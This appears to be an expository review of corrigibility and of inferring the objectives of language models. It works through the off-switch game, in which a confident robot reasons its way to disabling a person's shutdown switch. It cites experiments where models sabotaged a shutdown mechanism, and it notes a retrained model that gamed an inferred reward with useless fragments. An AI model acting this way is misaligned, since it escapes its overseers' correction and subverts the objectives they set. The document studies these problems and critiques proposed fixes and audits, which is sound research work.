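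A correction may not be enough to convince such a machine that its action is bad. In the example above, suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that its action is good, and the person reaches for the switch. She would do so 5 percent of the time if the action were good and 95 percent of the time if it were bad. By Bayes' theorem, the robot should still be 84 percent sure that the action is good, which gives the action an expected value of 5.2. The robot will therefore get around the switch if it can, and treat her objection as a mistake. A robot with no hypothesis under which the action is bad would still conclude that it is good, however often she objected.

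The problem can also arise before the robot is sure. At a probability of 0.6, deferring was worth 5.3. If the robot could instead disable the switch and investigate for itself with 99 percent accuracy, that would be worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.9, so it would choose to investigate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can get further information only from the person's decision about the switch. They acknowledge this limitation, noting that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

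Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine with a good model is right to stop deferring. If the person's true goal was among its hypotheses and it has learned from the evidence correctly, acting on what it knows serves her better than obeying her when she is mistaken. They see the wrong model as the problem and a better model as the solution. But people want an off switch largely in case the model is wrong. The proofs about mistaken demonstrators showed how a wrong model can lead a machine to make confident errors that observing more behaviour does not reveal.

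The two sides disagree about what a robot should do when it is confident but its model may be wrong. Suppose the robot's model makes it 99.9 percent sure that an action is good. If the model is right, deferring loses about 0.5 per action. But designers who think there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong and the action bad would want the robot to defer, because their confidence in the action is about 95 percent, below the 97.4 percent threshold for acting without deferring. To reach the same decision, the robot would have to include their doubts about its model in its own estimate, but it can't use the model to work out the probability of something the model leaves out.

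Designers could make the robot less sure of the goal than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this gives it more reason to defer to a human but makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions available.

The argument for deference also assumes that the machine is already trying to do what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem in itself, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates to that goal.

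### Incomplete preferences and a rule that comes first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose changing how a machine represents what people want. In their version of the game, the robot first learns from a person's choices between options, then suggests an alternative to what she would otherwise do. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her. This supports the case for tracking uncertainty, but a robot that does so still stops deferring once it is sure of her preferences and believes that she makes mistakes.

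Some apparent mistakes come from the way researchers collect preferences. A person may be unable to rank a well-paid job against one with more free time. If she must choose, she may pick one today and the other next week. A robot will treat this inconsistency as error, which in this model gives it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her say that two options are incomparable, which makes her preferences *incomplete*. They prove that if she is otherwise rational, deferring is then never clearly worse than the alternatives, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

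This doesn't answer the objection about fully updated deference. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if the robot has no uncertainty and the person really does make mistakes, deferring is always the worse choice, even with incomplete preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead applies incompleteness to the machine's preferences. His proposed agent has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so its willingness to shut down would not depend on being unsure of its goal.

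Benavoli and colleagues rely on a separate rule for shutdown rather than a bonus for obeying. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down and 10 for each task it completes. If ignoring the instruction would let it complete eleven more tasks, it would gain 110, so it should ignore the instruction. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but then every obedient option would have infinite value, and the robot couldn't tell a good way of doing its work from a bad one.

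They solve this by giving each option two scores. The first records whether the robot obeys the current instruction to shut down or keep running, and the second measures how well it does its task. The robot compares options by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. This is a *lexicographic* ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. No number of completed tasks can outweigh obeying the instruction, and the robot has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

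The rule works even if the robot is certain of a wrong goal, because its obedience doesn't depend on how much it still has to learn. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the first score into the system, since a robot that learns it from people's choices could learn it incorrectly. For example, if the data don't record whether the person wanted the robot to shut down each time, the robot may learn a general preference for running or for shutting down.

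They do not show how to train a language model to follow such a rule. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over what a user writes.

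Absolute priority is also hard to extend to instructions other than shutdown. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive. An instruction to shut down is much clearer when stopping is safe, such as when a qualified pilot can take over from an autopilot. But the rule only takes effect when someone gives the instruction, so a person still has to notice that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

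## Experiments that infer the objectives of language models

Researchers can give a human participant a goal, but they can't look up what she really wants and compare it with the inferred reward. They can sometimes make this comparison for a language model. Developers often finish training a model by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers who do this training themselves know the reward function, so they can give an IRL system only the model's answers and compare the reward it infers with the one used in training.

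In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred the rewards of two small models that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They then used the inferred rewards to classify texts as toxic or not, and were right 84 percent of the time for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one.

### Text as behaviour

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a sequence of choices in which the situation is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of a word. The environment is therefore completely known, and only the reward is unknown. Most of the experiments simplify this by treating a whole answer as one action. Nothing happens after the answer, so the ambiguity about immediate and later rewards mostly disappears.

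Researchers can also put the same question to a model thousands of times, and they can put it to the *baseline*, the same model before reinforcement learning. This matters because training usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline. If training fully succeeds, the probability that the model gives answer o to prompt p is

π(o | p) = π₀(o | p) · exp(R(p, o) / λ) / Z(p),

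where π₀ is the baseline's probability, R is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the baseline answers a prompt politely 20 percent of the time and rudely 80 percent of the time, and the trained model does each half the time. Training has quadrupled the odds of a polite answer, so with λ = 1, the reward for a polite answer must exceed the reward for a rude one by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. An observer who saw only the trained model would think the two rewards were equal.

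The observer doesn't need to know these percentages, because pairs of answers contain the same information. Given one answer from each model in random order, the probability that answer 1 came from the trained model is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂) / λ)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry* formula, published in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. It is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β = 1/λ. In the example, if one answer is polite and the other rude, there is an 80 percent chance that the polite one came from the trained model.

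In these experiments, the system treats the trained model's answer as the preferred one instead of having people judge the answers, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. The formula allows for cases in which the baseline gave the better answer.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on five known reward models, using a version in which the system distinguishes the trained model's answer from several baseline answers. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues then trained the baseline again, using the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the original model's 46 to 49 percent of the time, so the two were almost equally good.

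Increasing the number of pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and further pairs added little. A method that adjusted the baseline without producing a separate reward function reproduced the original model's behaviour slightly better, so the reason to infer a reward here is that people can inspect it.

### A posterior over a model's objectives

An inferred reward function may be only one of many that fit the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight reward functions that classified toxic text about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the function that suits the task, but that choice reflects what the developer wants and provides no evidence about the model.

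*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a posterior. The researchers used seven models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and a toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. Before training, the smaller models continued a set of high-risk prompts with toxic text 12 to 26 percent of the time, and training reduced this to 2 percent or less for most of them. The researchers then collected pairs of short continuations, one from the trained model and one from its baseline, for prompts from a public collection of 99,000.

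The reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent the text. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the likelihood of each pair under this reward. Each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, and the posterior gives it a mean and a variance.

The system divides the pairs into five rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by adding up the logarithms of the variances. The table compares one round with five for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

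| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the trained model's text scored higher | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance that a non-toxic text scores above a toxic one | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Sum of the logarithms of the variances | −196 | −897 |

Bou and colleagues interpret the last row as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity, but the reduction is less dramatic for each weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, and if each number has its own weight, the typical variance of a weight fell by about 29 percent.

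The measure can also fall while an ambiguity remains, because the calculation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. Suppose two features always occur together, like mud and sun in the first garden, and both weights start with a variance of 1. The data constrain only the sum of the weights, so the variance of their difference should stay at 2. But once the calculated variance of each weight falls to 0.01, the calculated variance of the difference is 0.02. The system appears to have learned which of the two features matters, although no pair of texts contained that information.

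### Inputs where the reward may be wrong

The next stage is to find texts on which the inferred reward should not be trusted. A toxicity judgement can be uncertain because the text is borderline or because the inferred reward is itself too uncertain. Bou and colleagues separate these causes by calculating how much a judgement on the text would reveal about the weights, which is the information gain used in active IRL.

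To test the check, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs from the variance of the inferred reward. The variance was higher for an affected output than for a clean one 86 to 88 percent of the time. The toxicity classifier's own scores did little better than chance, at 55 to 58 percent.

The reward's variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula. The variance of a weighted sum grows with the squares of the features, and the researchers had centred the features on the training data, so a text far from those data almost automatically gets a high variance. The check is therefore good at finding unusual texts, but it does not show whether the inferred reward is wrong on them. Researchers could test that by comparing the inferred reward with the true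 reward.

### Retraining on the inferred reward

In the last stage, Bou and colleagues trained the baseline again, using the average reward under the posterior. Toxicity fell about as much as it had under the true reward when they used the posterior from the second round or later. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to exploit errors in the reward, avoiding toxic words by writing useless fragments such as "Edit. And".

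The reward ranked about the same share of pairs correctly after one round as after five, so anyone using that share to decide when to stop would have had no warning against using the first posterior. A reward can rank ordinary answers well but score nonsense far too high, and training searches for the highest-scoring text, including kinds of text that neither model had produced before.

Successful retraining is limited evidence that the inferred reward is right, because any reward function that favours the same answers to these prompts would pass this test, just as goals A and C both lead the woman to the left of the pond. The researchers also tested the method on a second objective, helpfulness, and the inferred reward ranked about 73 percent of pairs correctly.

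### Does learning from failures narrow the possibilities?

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) proposes Failure-Aware IRL, which concentrates on the pairs of texts that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method fits one part of the reward to all the pairs and uses a second part to correct these failures, which must meet a stricter standard, such as a larger gap between the two scores. It gives the failures a large weight at first and reduces it during training. One version finds failures from the reward's scores alone. Another also uses toxicity labels to find texts that the reward misjudges.

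Patel and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs for each of several small models. A model they retrained on the inferred reward had a toxicity rate of about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward. The method therefore seems useful in practice.

They also claim to prove that it reduces ambiguity, because stricter requirements leave fewer reward functions. The argument has a gap. Suppose the preferred text must score at least 0.8 higher, and the system raises this to 1.6 for failures. A reward function with gaps of 0.8 no longer qualifies, but doubling all its weights makes it qualify again without changing how it ranks texts. The stricter requirement has therefore ruled out only the function's original scale.

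The Bradley–Terry version of the proof has a similar problem. It shows that counting some pairs more than once leaves fewer reward functions below a fixed limit on the total error, but this would be true even if the system chose those pairs at random. Both versions reuse the same data, so the method can change which compatible reward function the system selects, but it provides no new evidence to eliminate the others. The active methods that Sun and van der Schaar review also select uncertain comparisons, but they collect a new answer each time.

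A correct reward can also fail on some pairs. In the example of polite and rude answers, the trained model gave the rude one in a fifth of the pairs where the answers differed. A reward that correctly favours politeness ranks all of those pairs "wrongly". If those pairs counted four times as much as the others, the two groups would cancel out, and the inferred reward would show no preference for politeness. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake ambiguity for error.

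Their measurements allow a direct test of the claim. In the table, the distance between the inferred and true rewards ranges from 0, when they agree up to scale and an added constant, to at most 2. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Method | Chance that a non-toxic text scores above a toxic one | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed gap | 89.4% | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
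| Standard, Bradley–Terry | 88.5% | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failures found with labels, fixed gap | 90.4% | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failures found with labels, Bradley–Terry | 90.9% | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failures found from scores, fixed gap | 89.8% | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failures found from scores, Bradley–Terry | 92.2% | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

Patel and colleagues write that finding failures from the system's own scores brought the inferred reward closest to the true reward and made it vary less between runs, but their table shows the opposite on both points. The versions that used toxicity labels, which are additional evidence about the goal, came closer to the true reward. The version that best separated toxic from non-toxic texts was among the furthest from the true reward.

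Every method did worse when few of the pairs contrasted a toxic text with a non-toxic one, and Failure-Aware IRL could then do worse than standard IRL.

### Is the reported uncertainty good enough to stop on?

The Bayesian stopping tests for robots rely on the system's probabilities, so those probabilities have to be *calibrated*. For example, when the system predicts the results of comparisons with 80 percent probability, about 80 percent of those predictions should be correct.

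The Alignment Auditor's calibration is hard to judge from its published numbers. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, of 0.053 for Llama-3.2-1B. But each wrongly ranked pair contributes a squared difference of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 75.2 percent implies a score of at least 0.062. The reported score and the accuracy therefore can't describe the same probabilities, possibly because the researchers rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration.

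*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models. Two train several versions of all or part of the model and measure how much their scores differ. A third switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its scores change. The fourth is a Bayesian weighted sum of features, much like the Auditor's, but it also accounts for how errors in different weights are related, so its estimate of the difference between mud and sun would stay uncertain.

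The researchers trained these models on three sets of human or AI preferences, each with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested them on a separate benchmark. The Bayesian method did best in most settings but not all, and it depended heavily on starting from a language model that developers had already adapted to judging answers. Larger models tended to be overconfident.

The average calibration error was mostly below 10 percentage points. That may be adequate for choosing which pairs to ask about next, but a test that stops the questions at 95 percent confidence needs more precision. If the system is right only 85 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 95 percent, it will be wrong three times as often as the stated confidence implies.

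*RewardUQ* also checks the upper and lower limits that each method puts on a probability. The error in these limits was mostly below 4 percentage points, but it rose sharply for one method on the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. Limits add to this error only when the true frequency falls outside them, so a method that always gave limits of 0 and 100 percent would score perfectly. The researchers therefore also count how often a model is both confident and right.

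How confident a model appears depends on the multiplier that researchers apply to its uncertainty. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 1 and another 0, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. *RewardUQ* uses a multiplier of 0.5 for the Bayesian method, which gives ranges of 0.75 to 1.25 and −0.25 to 0.25. These don't overlap, so the model counts as confident. With a multiplier of 2, which *RewardUQ* uses for two of the other methods, the ranges are 0 to 2 and −1 to 1. These overlap, so the model counts as unsure. A system that stopped asking once the ranges separated would therefore stop with a multiplier of 0.5 but continue with a multiplier of 2, given the same evidence.

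Perfect calibration on familiar comparisons would still leave ambiguities like the one between mud and sun, so calibration can't measure how much a system could lose by acting on the inferred reward in a new setting.

Language models are good for testing stopping rules. Researchers could train many models on different known rewards, let a rule decide how many pairs to use for each, and measure the true regret after retraining. By design, *RewardUQ* measures uncertainty outside any training or data-collection loop, and Bou and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, so neither tests a stopping rule.

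### From a trained model to a person

These experiments are useful for finding bad methods, because a method that fails to recover a known reward from a language model is unlikely to do better with a person. For example, one version of Failure-Aware IRL became a better toxicity classifier while moving away from the true objective. Researchers could measure this only because they knew the true reward, which they wouldn't know for a person.

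Success with language models is harder to carry over to people because researchers have much less to work with. There is no baseline version of the woman in the garden that has all her habits and skills but not her goals. With a model, researchers also know how training turned the reward into behaviour. In a person, the link between goals and behaviour is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

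When behaviour reflects a goal poorly, the reward inferred from it can be poor too. Joselowitz and colleagues applied their method to a model whose training had gone wrong, and the inferred reward classified texts no better than chance. They could tell that the training was at fault because they knew what the model had been trained to do, whereas someone observing a person does not know the person's goal in advance.

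In most of these tests, the researchers also knew what kind of objective to look for and chose prompts that would bring it out. A harder test is to plant an objective that an auditor doesn't expect. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote a fictional dessert brand or to argue for Ptolemy's astronomy. Its method examines the models' internal activity instead of inferring a reward, and it ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six sets of runs. But the researchers found the feature by comparing texts that showed the objective with texts that didn't, so they still knew what to look for.

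Even a perfectly recovered training objective would show only what developers rewarded, which can differ from what people wanted. In one test, Beigi and colleagues inferred a reward and found 22 features in it that favoured long-winded answers, through padding, repetition and needless caveats. To recognise these features as faults, they needed answers that someone had already identified as bad.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another possible benchmark for inferring human goals, which is to compare inferred rewards with models of how people work out each other's intentions. A system that matched these models would understand people about as well as people understand each other, and would probably make some of the same mistakes.
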